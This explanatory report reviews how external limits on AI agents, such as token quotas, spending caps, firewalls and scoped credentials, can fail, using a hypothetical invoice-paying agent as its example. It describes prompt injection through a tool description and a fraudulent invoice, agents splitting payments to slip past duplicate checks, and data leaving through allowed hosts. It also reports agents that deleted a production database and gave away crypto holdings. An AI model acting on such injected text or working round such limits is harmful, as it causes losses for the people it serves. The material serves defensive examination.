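*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a review published in November, shows how such a limit can fail. In its example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item, and together they buy two without either exceeding its own limit. A single agent can also buy two if it retries a purchase after a timeout and the first attempt had gone through.

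The proposed remedy for the first problem is to reserve part of the shared allowance before each purchase. Checking the balance and reserving the amount must be one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last of the allowance. For the second problem, each operation carries an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries, so the service can recognise a duplicate. If it is unclear whether a payment went through, the reservation should stay in place until the service confirms the outcome.

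Zhou and Zhang point out that identifiers work less well for AI agents than for ordinary software, because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If the invoice agent gets no reply after preparing a $4,800 payment, it might prepare two $2,400 payments, each with a new identifier and well under the $5,000 limit. A daily total would include all three payments but would not identify the last two as duplicates. The payment service could identify the duplicates if it matched payments to invoice numbers.

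An examiner could ask the firm to run two tests on a copy of the payment system. The first would submit two simultaneous payments that together exceed the daily total, and the second would submit another payment against an invoice the firm has already paid. The service should refuse one payment in each test. This firm has declared no daily total, so it could not run the first test.

### Network isolation

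Network isolation restricts which machines a deployment can contact. An operator first blocks all egress, meaning traffic that leaves the environment, and then makes exceptions for a list of allowed hosts. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, built a system that does this for MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to tools such as a file system or web browser through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Their system runs each MCP server in a container, an isolated compartment on the host computer, and sets up its network access in four steps:

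1. The container downloads and installs the server's software, before any network restrictions apply.
2. It looks up the numerical address of each allowed host.
3. It adds a firewall rule permitting outbound traffic to each of those addresses.
4. It blocks all other traffic.

The operating system enforces these rules beneath the tool, so an attacker who persuades the model to contact another host still cannot get through the firewall. The order of the steps matters to an examiner because software that runs during installation has an open connection. The use of numerical addresses also matters, because large hosting companies often serve many websites from one address, and a rule meant to allow one site may also allow the others.

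A firewall of this kind supports the claim that the deployment cannot connect directly to a fourth host. It does not support the claim that data can reach only three places, because each allowed host may pass on what it receives. Suppose the invoice agent's three hosts are the model provider's API, an accounting system and a payment service:

- **Model provider.** If the API includes a web-search tool that runs on the provider's own machines, the agent can send search terms to the open web without crossing the firm's firewall.
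- **Accounting system.** If it emails payment notices and lets the agent edit the address and text, the agent can write to anyone.
- **Payment service.** It sends a reference line to the recipient's bank, and the agent could put data from other invoices there.

The boundary therefore includes every allowed service and whatever that service can reach. A service's owner can also change it without telling the firm. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted inputs stay the same. The firewall rules would still be correct, but the agent's data would go somewhere new.

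A firm can shorten the list by running more of the system itself. Du and colleagues recommend placing an agent on a computer with direct access to the instrument controls and choosing a model service that the computer can reach from its network, which is typically private and isolated. The laboratory can host the model on its own machines to avoid connecting to an outside provider. If the invoice firm did the same, it would have two hosts left to explain, but it would also have custody of the model's weights.

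The examiner should ask for the rules that the firewall has actually loaded and the results of attempts to reach forbidden hosts from inside the environment, by name and by IP address. For each allowed host, the firm should also list the features the agent can use and where those features can send data. Compiling that list may take longer than setting up the firewall, but without it the examiner knows only where the data goes first.

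### Restricted credentials

A restricted credential limits what a service will do at the agent's request. The service, or a login system it trusts, issues a signed token that identifies the agent, lists the permitted operations and gives an expiry time. The agent's software attaches the token to each request. The service checks the signature and expiry time, compares the request with the listed operations, and complies or refuses. Because the service does the checking, the limit applies even to requests from outside the firm's network.

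**Scope.** A token's scope is the set of operations it permits, and it can be wider than what the firm approved. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would deliver any document to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement formally. Let *P* be the approved policy, *M(P)* the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E(M(P))* the effects that those controls allow. If the function *α* translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, then:

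*α(E(M(P)))* ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

The controls must block everything the policy forbids. They may also block some things it permits, though the system may then do less useful work. The invoice firm's policy is presumably to pay suppliers what they are owed, but the credential allows any payment up to $5,000. Unless the payment service also checks the recipient, the controls allow payments that the policy forbids.

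A scope can also match the agent's plan exactly and still be wider than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report: processing approved records locally, or retrieving a larger dataset and sending it to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it has, but the first would do the job with fewer. An examiner could fairly ask why the invoice agent needs to prepare payments if it could fill in a form for an employee instead.

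**Lifetime.** A short lifetime restricts how long a stolen token remains useful. A thief can use a 15-minute token for at most 15 minutes, while a permanent key works until somebody revokes it. Neither expiry nor revocation undoes what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking a credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted or recall information someone has received.

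**Custody.** The firm can keep the credential out of the agent's environment. The agent sends its request to an intermediary, which holds the credential, checks the request and contacts the service on the agent's behalf. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and the intermediary carries out only the operation that matches. The agent cannot reveal a credential it has never held, but it can still ask the intermediary to do anything the rules permit. Custody therefore protects against theft of the credential but not against misuse of the agent.

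The firm should show the examiner the scope as the payment service interprets it, the expiry time and where the key is stored. It should also search the agent's environment for other credentials, because a carefully restricted token offers little protection if the agent can read a file containing an administrator's password.

#### The confused deputy

A program can use even a well-scoped credential on behalf of the wrong person. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with broad rights that acts for someone with narrow ones. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that also contained the company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing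 file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The invoice agent is vulnerable to the same trick. A supplier is allowed to submit an invoice but not to order a payment, whereas the agent can both read the invoice and prepare the payment. If a fraudster sends an invoice with a note that the supplier's bank details have changed, the agent may prepare a payment of $4,900 to the new account. This would stay within all four limits, because the credential is valid, the payment service is an allowed host, the amount is below $5,000 and the request costs a few cents in model usage.

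Zhou and Zhang propose a distinction that addresses this problem, though they do not use Hardy's term. A source of information may help an agent choose among actions the user has already authorised, without having the authority to add new ones. In their example, a trusted directory may supply an approved recipient's address, but a retrieved document cannot authorise the agent to copy in somebody else. Similarly, an invoice could supply the amount and due date, but the bank account would have to come from the firm's supplier register, which the agent could not edit. The payment service should enforce this rule, since an agent that would change an account number because of a note might also disregard its instructions.

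### AgentBound's tests of combined restrictions

AgentBound restricts access to files, the network and the environment variables in which programs often keep keys. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, modelled on Android app permission lists, that declares the kinds of access it needs. The user then approves specifics, such as one folder or one web address, and the container blocks everything else. Bühler and colleagues examined how accurately software could write the manifests and how many attacks the container stopped.

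The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to generate manifests from the source code of 296 of the most popular MCP servers. Most of the servers needed wide access: 83.1% had to make outgoing network connections, 79.6% to read environment variables and 74.1% to read files. The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. The developers of 17 servers accepted them, four rejected them, four were still discussing them and the rest did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions, so it is based on very few developers, and those who replied may not be typical.

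In a second, more thorough check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. They agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or about 96%. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were permissions that the software had left out, which would tend to make a tool fail. The other six were permissions that the software had included but the researchers had not considered necessary. Those six matter more to an examiner, because an unnecessary permission widens the boundary without causing any visible fault.

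For the security tests, the researchers first built a server that tried to steal a private login key. Without restrictions, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it could not read the key. The network block alone would have prevented the theft, as long as no allowed host could pass the key on.

They then ran four malicious or vulnerable servers from a public dataset. AgentBound blocked the two that secretly redirected traffic to another address. It did not block an SQL injection, in which an attacker hides a database command in ordinary input, because the server needed its database connection to work. It also did not block a time-telling tool whose description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through another account. That was a confused deputy attack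 much like the one with the false invoice, because the tool had no permission to move money but influenced an agent that did.

In a further set of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, the container stopped the attacks on six, failed to stop those on three and partly stopped the attack on the tenth, which combined several methods. The attacks that got through either stayed within the declared permissions or did not touch system resources such as files or networks. The restrictions caused little delay, adding an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and a few hundred milliseconds when a server started.

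This is good evidence that containers can enforce a declared list of permissions, although the researchers tested few attacks and had written or checked the manifests themselves. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who exploited a flaw in Docker, the container software, could bypass the protections. For an examiner reading the invoice firm's application, the results also suggest that external limits of this kind can stop the agent from going outside its permissions, but those permissions could still allow a fraudulent payment to a wrong account.

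### The invoice agent's limits

The table applies these points to the firm's application, with its credential and payment limit in separate rows because they need different evidence.

| Declared limit | What enforces it | Claim it supports | Evidence to ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token quota, with no number or period stated | The model provider's servers | The account cannot process more than a fixed amount of text in a given time | The figure, bucket size, models covered and treatment of cached text; refusals from a load test | What the agent does within the quota |
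| $400 a day on model usage | The firm's gateway, or the provider if it offers a daily cap | Running costs stay below $400 plus a calculated overshoot | Whether the cap stops usage or sends an alert; billing delay; highest hourly cost; who can lift the cap | All payments to suppliers |
| Network access to three hosts | The firewall around the agent's environment | The agent cannot connect directly to a fourth host | The loaded rules; failed attempts to reach other hosts; a list of where each allowed host can send data | Data that the three hosts pass on, and a break-in to one of them |
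| One credential, to read invoices and prepare payments | The accounting system and the payment service | The credential permits no other operations | The scope as each service interprets it; expiry time; where the firm keeps the key; a search for other credentials | Payments to the wrong account |
| $5,000 per payment | The payment service | No single payment exceeds $5,000 | A refused test payment of $5,001; tests with simultaneous and duplicate payments | The number and total of payments, including large sums split into small ones |

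## Testing whether a limit reduces severity or only scale

The scale of harm is how many harmful acts occur, and its severity is how bad a single one is. Spending caps, and quotas as firms usually set them, reduce scale but do little to reduce severity. A fraudulent $5,000 payment costs the invoice firm $5,000 whether its agent prepares one payment that day or 2,000. Critics of external limits can argue that this misses the main reason for a rule about "capabilities of concern", which is severity. Their argument is weaker where the harm takes a model a great deal of work, and it is wrong about network and credential limits, which can reduce severity too.

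### A simple model of expected harm

Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts at something harmful, each with the same chance *p* of success, and each success does harm *h*. Then:

expected harm = *n* × *p* × *h*

A quota acts on *n*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using almost the same factors, but splits *n* into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. Experts, and language models playing experts, estimated how much AI would raise each factor, and no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers because the estimates are so uncertain, but the results give little reason to expect that limiting attempts alone would be enough.

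If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance per attempt and a loss of $10 million per success:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Harm of one success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 100 | 9.5% | $10 million | $1 million |
| 10 | 1.0% | $10 million | $100,000 |

Cutting the quota from 1,000 attempts to 100 removes 90% of the expected harm, so an insurer would charge much less for the risk. The chance of a $10 million loss falls from 63% to just under 10%, which is still a problem for an examiner who has to certify that the loss will not happen. Most quotas also refill. If the agent gets 100 attempts a day and uses them all, it will have made 1,000 after ten days, and the chance of the loss will again be 63%.

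Some harmful acts need only one attempt. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, a rental management platform. The hosting company later recovered the data. The deletion took a single request, so any quota that let the agent work at all would have allowed it.

The same was true of Lobstar Wilde, an AI trading bot that misread a request for a small donation and sent a stranger all its holdings of a cryptocurrency. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts their value at $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts their value at the time at roughly $250,000 and reports that the bot sent 1,000 times as many tokens as intended. The loss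 apparently stopped there because the wallet was empty.

### What a serious result costs in model usage

A spending cap could still prevent a severe harm if causing it even once cost more than the cap. The best published cost figures are for software flaws, and they are low.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash machines remotely. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. Someone planning such a search should therefore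 budget $20,000, but the $50 figure matters more to an examiner, because a cap rules out the result only if it is lower than the cost of the successful run.

Other results cost less. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, for under £150 in model usage. The whole project used less than £1,000. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND had publicly available Claude models attempt a set of hacking challenges. The models solved each one in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones. Both exercises used systems without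 active defenders, so the figures cover finding or exploiting a weakness, not doing actual damage.

The security company Irregular proposed a useful measure, which AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains: cost per success, or the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a cap allows many attempts, the chance of at least one success before the money runs out is approximately:

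1 − *e*^(−cap ÷ cost per success)

A cap equal to the cost per success leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a cap of about a hundredth of the cost per success.

Firms have recently introduced many caps on AI spending to save money, not to prevent hacking. *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) lists several, and *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (Business of GTM, 2026) gives another. The table compares these caps with the $20,000 cost per success from the OpenBSD search.

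| Cap | Amount per month | Chance of one comparable find in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, centrally funded use of Claude, per employee | $29 | 0.1% |
| Salesforce, highest budget for sales and service roles | $1,000 | 4.9% |
| Uber, per engineer | $1,500 | 7.2% |
| Apple, $200 a day for some engineers, over 20 working days | $4,000 | 18% |
| The invoice firm, $400 a day for 30 days | $12,000 | 45% |

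These percentages are rough because they rest on one discovery, by a model that Anthropic did not make generally available, and assume that someone spends the whole budget on the search. Even so, of the monthly caps here, only Accenture's is below the $50 that the successful run might have cost. Apple's planned daily cap of $25 for some teams might interrupt such a run, but the agent could continue the next day if it had saved its work.

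Without caps, the bill for a search of this size might not look unusual. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reported in August that some Microsoft employees were using between $10,000 and $28,000 of AI a month, compared with a median of $300. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, cites an average of around $7,500 per employee a month at the businesses that use AI most.

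The cost of finding a flaw is also a poor guide to the damage it can do, which depends on how many machines run the software and how long they stay unpatched. Anthropic (2026) reported on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%.

### When a tight quota can put an outcome out of reach

On long tasks, *p* is not fixed, as assumed so far, but depends on how much computation the model may use in one attempt. Below some amount, it may be near zero, and a quota under that amount would rule the outcome out rather than just make it rarer. This is the best argument for accepting a quota as evidence about severity, and AISI's measurements support it.

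*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. Each model had five attempts at a task under each test condition. In the main experiment, each attempt could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, usually far more than testers allow. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in one of the two conditions they learned whether each answer was right.

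The extra computation helped much more on some benchmarks than on others:

- **FrontierMath**, a set of expert-level mathematics problems: scores rose by about 12 percentage points between 1 million and 10 million tokens.
- **Humanity's Last Exam**, a set of specialist questions: scores rose by about 12 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.
- **SWE-Bench Pro**, a set of software repairs: scores rose by only 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens.
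- **HealthBench**, a set of medical conversations: scores rose by 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens.
- **AISI's short hacking challenges**: all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts the cybersecurity results into working time. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the leading models' horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

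Across the software and hacking tasks that AISI analysed, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long job, and billions on a week's work. If a harm takes an expert a week, an agent limited to 200,000 tokens per job has far fewer than it would need. Evaluators use Irregular's cost-per-success curve to find the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. An examiner could use the same curve to check that a firm's quota sits where successes are rare and the cost of each is extremely high.

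However, the quota has to cover the whole task, which ordinary rate limits do not. At 2 million input tokens a minute, the rate in Anthropic's caching example, an agent uses 30 million tokens in 15 minutes.

Spending caps are usually too loose as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimates the same run at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. At those prices, 30 million tokens cost about $26, $14 and 36 cents respectively. On average these models stalled well short of the last step, so a complete attack could cost more. But cheap models are getting closer. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, using no more than 100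 million tokens.

As models improve, they also need less computation to complete the same task. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study from March, compared seven models on this range and on a simulated industrial control system. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had almost always solved the longest of its short-form hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take a person up to 12 hours, well above the two-hour estimate for that budget from a fitted trend. A quota that blocked a 12-hour attack by the firm's old model may therefore not block it after an upgrade. A safety case that relies on a quota should name the model version and expire when the firm replaces that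 version.

Someone with better software might finish the same attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, even using the models that AISI tested. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. But AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and attacking a well-guarded network would probably take more tokens. An examiner cannot tell from these tests which effect is larger, so the firm would need a wide margin.

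A small token quota doesn't help with harms that take little work. HealthBench scores stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, so in that test a small quota left the models with nearly all their ability to give medical advice, good or bad. An agent can delete a database or redirect a payment with even fewer tokens.

### Adding up usage across agents and accounts

A limit on each agent does not bound a group of them. If *k* agents may each make *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏⁿ. Ten agents with 100 attempts each can make 1,000 in total, which raises the chance of success from the earlier example's 9.5% to 63%. Spending also adds up across users. A hundred engineers under Uber's cap could together spend $150,000 a month, enough for seven searches like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw.

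A limit on each agent could stop a group of agents from completing a long task, provided that each agent starts from the beginning. Ten agents that each stop a tenth of the way through would never finish. McFadyen and colleagues found some evidence for this. In their study, dividing a fixed budget among several shorter attempts worked best on separate questions and worst on tasks where the model's earlier actions change its surroundings, as they do in hacking.

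Sperisen and colleagues saw that condition fail when one AI model used the progress a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. If agents can leave notes for each other, or find and use access that another has gained, their combined budget is what matters. Twenty agents with 2 million tokens each have 40 million, more than the 30 million at which a model first finished The Last Ones.

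The examiner therefore needs to know which accounts each counter covers. Even a counter for the whole organisation misses usage on an account with another provider, an employee's personal subscription, or an open-weight model on the firm's own computers, where nobody charges by the token. The firm could close some of these gaps by sending all its model traffic through one gateway and blocking other routes.

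A firm cannot count what strangers do with their own accounts. In Murray and colleagues' terms, a deployer's quota limits one actor's attempts but not the number of actors. If any copy of the model could cause a harm, the examiner can learn almost nothing about the total risk from the invoice firm's quota. The customer checks in ControlAI's proposed compute licence might let a cloud provider link several accounts to one person, but only on its own machines.

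### Network and credential limits

Limits on access reduce severity by restricting what an act can affect. Railway, which hosted the database in the PocketOS deletion, published an account by a staff member, Abdelwahab, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the customer's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or to one environment in a project, such as a test copy. With a token for the test copy, the same request could not have reached the live database. Railway has an interest in describing its product favourably, but Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

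Being able to undo an act also limits its severity. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface, so an agent's owner now has 48 hours to notice and reverse a deletion, although the agent is just as likely to make one as before.

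Access limits cap severity only if the model cannot defeat them. AISI's exercise on its own platform shows both their value and how they can fail. The test copy was separate from the live system and held no real data, so no researcher's work was at risk. Within the copy, permissions should have kept each user out of the others' files, but a model got around them by combining five steps, at a cost of under £150. Many ordinary spending caps would allow such an attempt, and a model that defeats a credential limit raises *h*, perhaps enormously. The factors in the expected-harm formula are therefore not independent.

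Access limits also do little to prevent harm that a person carries out using the system's answers. If an employee asks the invoice agent for help with a weapon and reads the answer on the screen, neither the firewall nor the payment credential is involved.

### The invoice agent's worst single day

For false payments, the most the firm can lose in a day is the smallest of these amounts:

- the number of payments the agent can prepare × $5,000;
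- the daily total that the payment service allows, if there is one;
- the money available in the firm's account, including any overdraft.

The $5,000 limit applies to each payment, not to the daily total. At 20 cents of model usage per payment, the $400 cap allows 2,000 payments, or $10 million. Nobody chose that figure as an acceptable loss, and it changes with the price of the model. A model at half the price would raise it to $20 million. Even at the original price, a billing delay that let the agent spend $2,400 would raise it to $60 million.

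In practice the account would run out first. If it held $2 million, the agent could empty it with 400 payments and about $80 of model usage. None of the firm's declared limits would stop the payments, and the firm would be relying on its bank balance to cap the loss, much as the owner of the trading bot was.

| Limit | What it acts on | Most the firm could lose to false payments in a day |
|---|---|---|
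| Token quota, with no figure stated | Number of payments | Unknown |
| $400 a day on model usage | Number of payments | $10 million, or more if billing data arrives late |
| Three allowed hosts | Which systems the agent can reach | Unchanged, because the payment service is one of the three |
| Credential with a $5,000 limit | Size of each payment | No daily figure |
| Account balance, undeclared | Total loss | $2 million |
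| Daily total of $60,000, if the firm added one | Total loss | $60,000 |

The missing limit is one on the daily total across all the firm's agents and logins. The firm could set it slightly above its highest legitimate daily total, and its bank may be able to enforce it. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* describes thresholds that US banks can set on the value and frequency of instant payments for different groups of customers. The network's own maximum would not help much, because it allows single payments of up to $10 million from November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025). ABA Banking Journal's *FedNow to raise transaction limit to $10M* (2025) notes that banks can set lower limits.

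The agent could also cause harm without making false payments. Its credential lets it read invoices, and the firm has declared no limit on how many, so it could expose all of them in one day through an allowed host. It might also break into one of the three hosts, and the losses could then extend to whatever that host controls. At the Opus prices above, $400 buys about 470 million tokens, nearly 16 times what a model needed to finish AISI's simulated attack.

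A token budget for each invoice would be more convincing. At those prices, the 20 cents the firm spends on an invoice would buy about 235,000 tokens. If the firm stopped the agent at 250,000 tokens and started it afresh for the next invoice, each session would have less than 1% of the 30 million. The firm could then argue that the agent could not carry out a long attack on a host, and test this by running the same version of the model, with the same budget, against copies of the hosts. It would also have to check that the agent could not leave notes for later sessions, for instance in the reference line of a payment. The budget would not stop a false invoice with new bank details, but the daily total would limit the firm's loss to $60,000 before the next morning.

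## Checking that the limits are configured as declared

A daily total of $60,000 would protect the invoice firm only if the payment service enforced it. An administrator might set the total separately for each login, so that three logins could pay out $180,000 a day, or might enter it in the test copy of the payment system and forget the live one. The application would still list the total as $60,000, and everyone at the firm would believe it. This is misconfiguration, a setting that unintentionally makes the real limits differ from the declared ones.

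Misconfigured software, unlike flawed software, works correctly but with the wrong settings. Misconfiguration often starts with a default that nobody changed. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives default passwords as a typical example and warns that misconfiguration can happen at any layer of a system. The invoice firm's limits depend on settings in at least five places: the model provider's account, the gateway, the firewall, the accounting system and the payment service. If the settings in each place had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error in at least one place would be almost 10%.

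Permissions are particularly hard to get right. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* points out that cloud services divide permissions so finely that administrators under ordinary time pressure can hardly judge which ones are excessive. In data from inside suppliers' cloud accounts, organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions that checks had found. An examiner should therefore ask for the firm's list of known but unrepaired faults as well as look for new ones.

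### Recent figures on misconfiguration

Security vendors, including ManageEngine in *Cloud security threats*, often describe misconfiguration as the most common cause of cloud breaches. Reports from 2026 don't support this, though they measure different things. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) has two sets of figures on how intruders first got in, one for Google's own platform and one for cases that Mandiant, its security consultancy, handled on any platform. Verizon counts confirmed breaches, in which someone unauthorised obtained data. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, polled more than 500 experts for the ranking in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026).

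| Source | What it measures | Result for misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, own platform | First point of entry in a subset of incidents, July to December 2025 | 21%, behind software flaws (44.5%) and weak or missing credentials (27.2%) |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant cases | First point of entry in cloud and online software cases, July to December 2025 | 7% |
| Verizon | Confirmed breaches of all kinds, November 2024 to October 2025 | Less than 8%, which is the share for all employee errors together |
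| Cloud Security Alliance | Experts' opinions of the most significant threats | Fifth of 11, down from first in 2024 |

The two Google Cloud figures cover the same six months but differ by a factor of three. The gap is even wider for software flaws, which account for 44.5% of entries on Google's platform and 2% in the Mandiant cases, so the figures depend heavily on which incidents are counted. On Google's platform, misconfiguration's share fell from 29.4% in the first half of 2025. Google Cloud suggests that its secure default settings may have pushed attackers towards other methods. That may be right, but these are shares of an unstated total, and attacks on software flaws rose so sharply that misconfiguration's share could have fallen even if the number of cases did not.

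Verizon defines misconfiguration narrowly, as putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. It groups this with other errors, such as sending documents to the wrong person, and together these errors caused 1,750 of more than 22,000 breaches. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), their share was 25% in the 2024 edition and 12% in 2025. However, Verizon has also been collecting more cases in bulk from extortion and ransomware campaigns, which reduces the share of everything else. A spending cap that failed to stop an agent would not appear in these figures, because no data would leak.

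An examiner would count a credential with too much access as a misconfigured limit, but the Cloud Security Alliance puts excessive permissions under identity and access management, which its experts ranked first. Misconfiguration might therefore return to the top of that list if it were defined to include excessive permissions. The definition should not include all identity problems, however, since many involve a thief using a stolen password on a correctly configured system.

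The ranking also changes if one counts leaked records instead of incidents. According to IBM's *Leaking Cloud Databases and Servers Expose Over 1 Billion Records* (2017), misconfigured servers accounted for 71% of the records reported leaked that year up to September. Just 24 incidents had exposed more than 1.3 billion records. Those figures are old, but they suggest that a small share of incidents can cause a large share of the harm.

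### Gartner's forecast about customer fault

The most repeated statistic on this subject is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, not a measurement. TechRadar's *The public cloud is not safe* quotes an early version from Gartner's predictions for 2016, which said that 95% of cloud security failures would be the customer's fault by 2020. Gartner (2018) predicted at least 95% through 2022. Panetta's *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019) gave the figure as 99% through 2025, in a list of predictions without any data. *Top Cloud Security Challenges Businesses Face*, a page by the security vendor Kratikal, moves the date to 2026 and adds that misconfiguration will be the driving factor.

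Customer fault is a much broader category than misconfiguration. It also includes, for example, never installing a security update. Gartner, quoted in Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight*, attributes nearly all successful attacks to "customer misconfiguration, mismanagement and mistakes". The forecast could therefore be accurate even if misconfiguration caused very few failures. Google Cloud's recent figures for its own platform are consistent with that possibility. Attackers most often got in through flaws in software that customers managed themselves, and those attacks did not breach Google's core infrastructure.

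An examiner needs to know less about where misconfiguration ranks than about how often settings are wrong in deployments that nobody has attacked. A share of breaches doesn't measure that. Verizon's automated checks of more than 11 million desktops and servers come closer. Of the devices assessed, 97% failed the check on locking an account after repeated failed logins, and 90% failed the one on requiring passwords of at least 15 characters. These checks compare devices with recommended settings, not with what their owners had declared, so they don't give the chance that the invoice firm's firewall is wrong, though they do make it unreasonable to assume that it is configured correctly.

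### Capital One and Amazon

The best-known case is the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One, which Cyberhaven's *Misconfiguration* (2026) lists among the largest data exposures of this kind. An intruder used a firewall in the bank's cloud account as a confused deputy, sending it requests that it should have refused but instead passed on. This gave the intruder a credential that could read the bank's stored files, and the intruder copied personal data on roughly 100 million people. The firewall was misconfigured and the credential gave too much access, and an examiner who had tested only one of these could have missed the other.

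In a smaller case, the Financial Times reported that AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. One of them, in December 2025, involved Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon replied that the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), not AI. The Decoder quotes the company as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

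Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. But if its explanation is right, the company that designed the permission system had given one of its own engineers more access than it realised and learned this from an outage, which is hardly reassuring for a firm that wants to rely on external limits.

### The configuration check

The examiner first compares the declared settings with the actual ones. For each limit in the application, the examiner needs the value from the running system: the rules the firewall has loaded, the permissions the payment service attaches to the credential, and the cap in force. Diagrams and setup files are not enough, because they record what someone meant to install. The comparison should catch typing errors, forgotten exceptions and unchanged defaults. It will miss anything the application does not list, such as a second network connection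 or a stray credential.

The tester then attempts forbidden connections from inside the agent's environment, using the agent's own account. If someone has switched the firewall off, the first attempt will reveal it. The tester should also check that a connection to an allowed host succeeds at the same time, because a broken test tool would fail to connect even without a firewall. The tester should control the forbidden host and check what arrives there, because data can get out even if no reply comes back.

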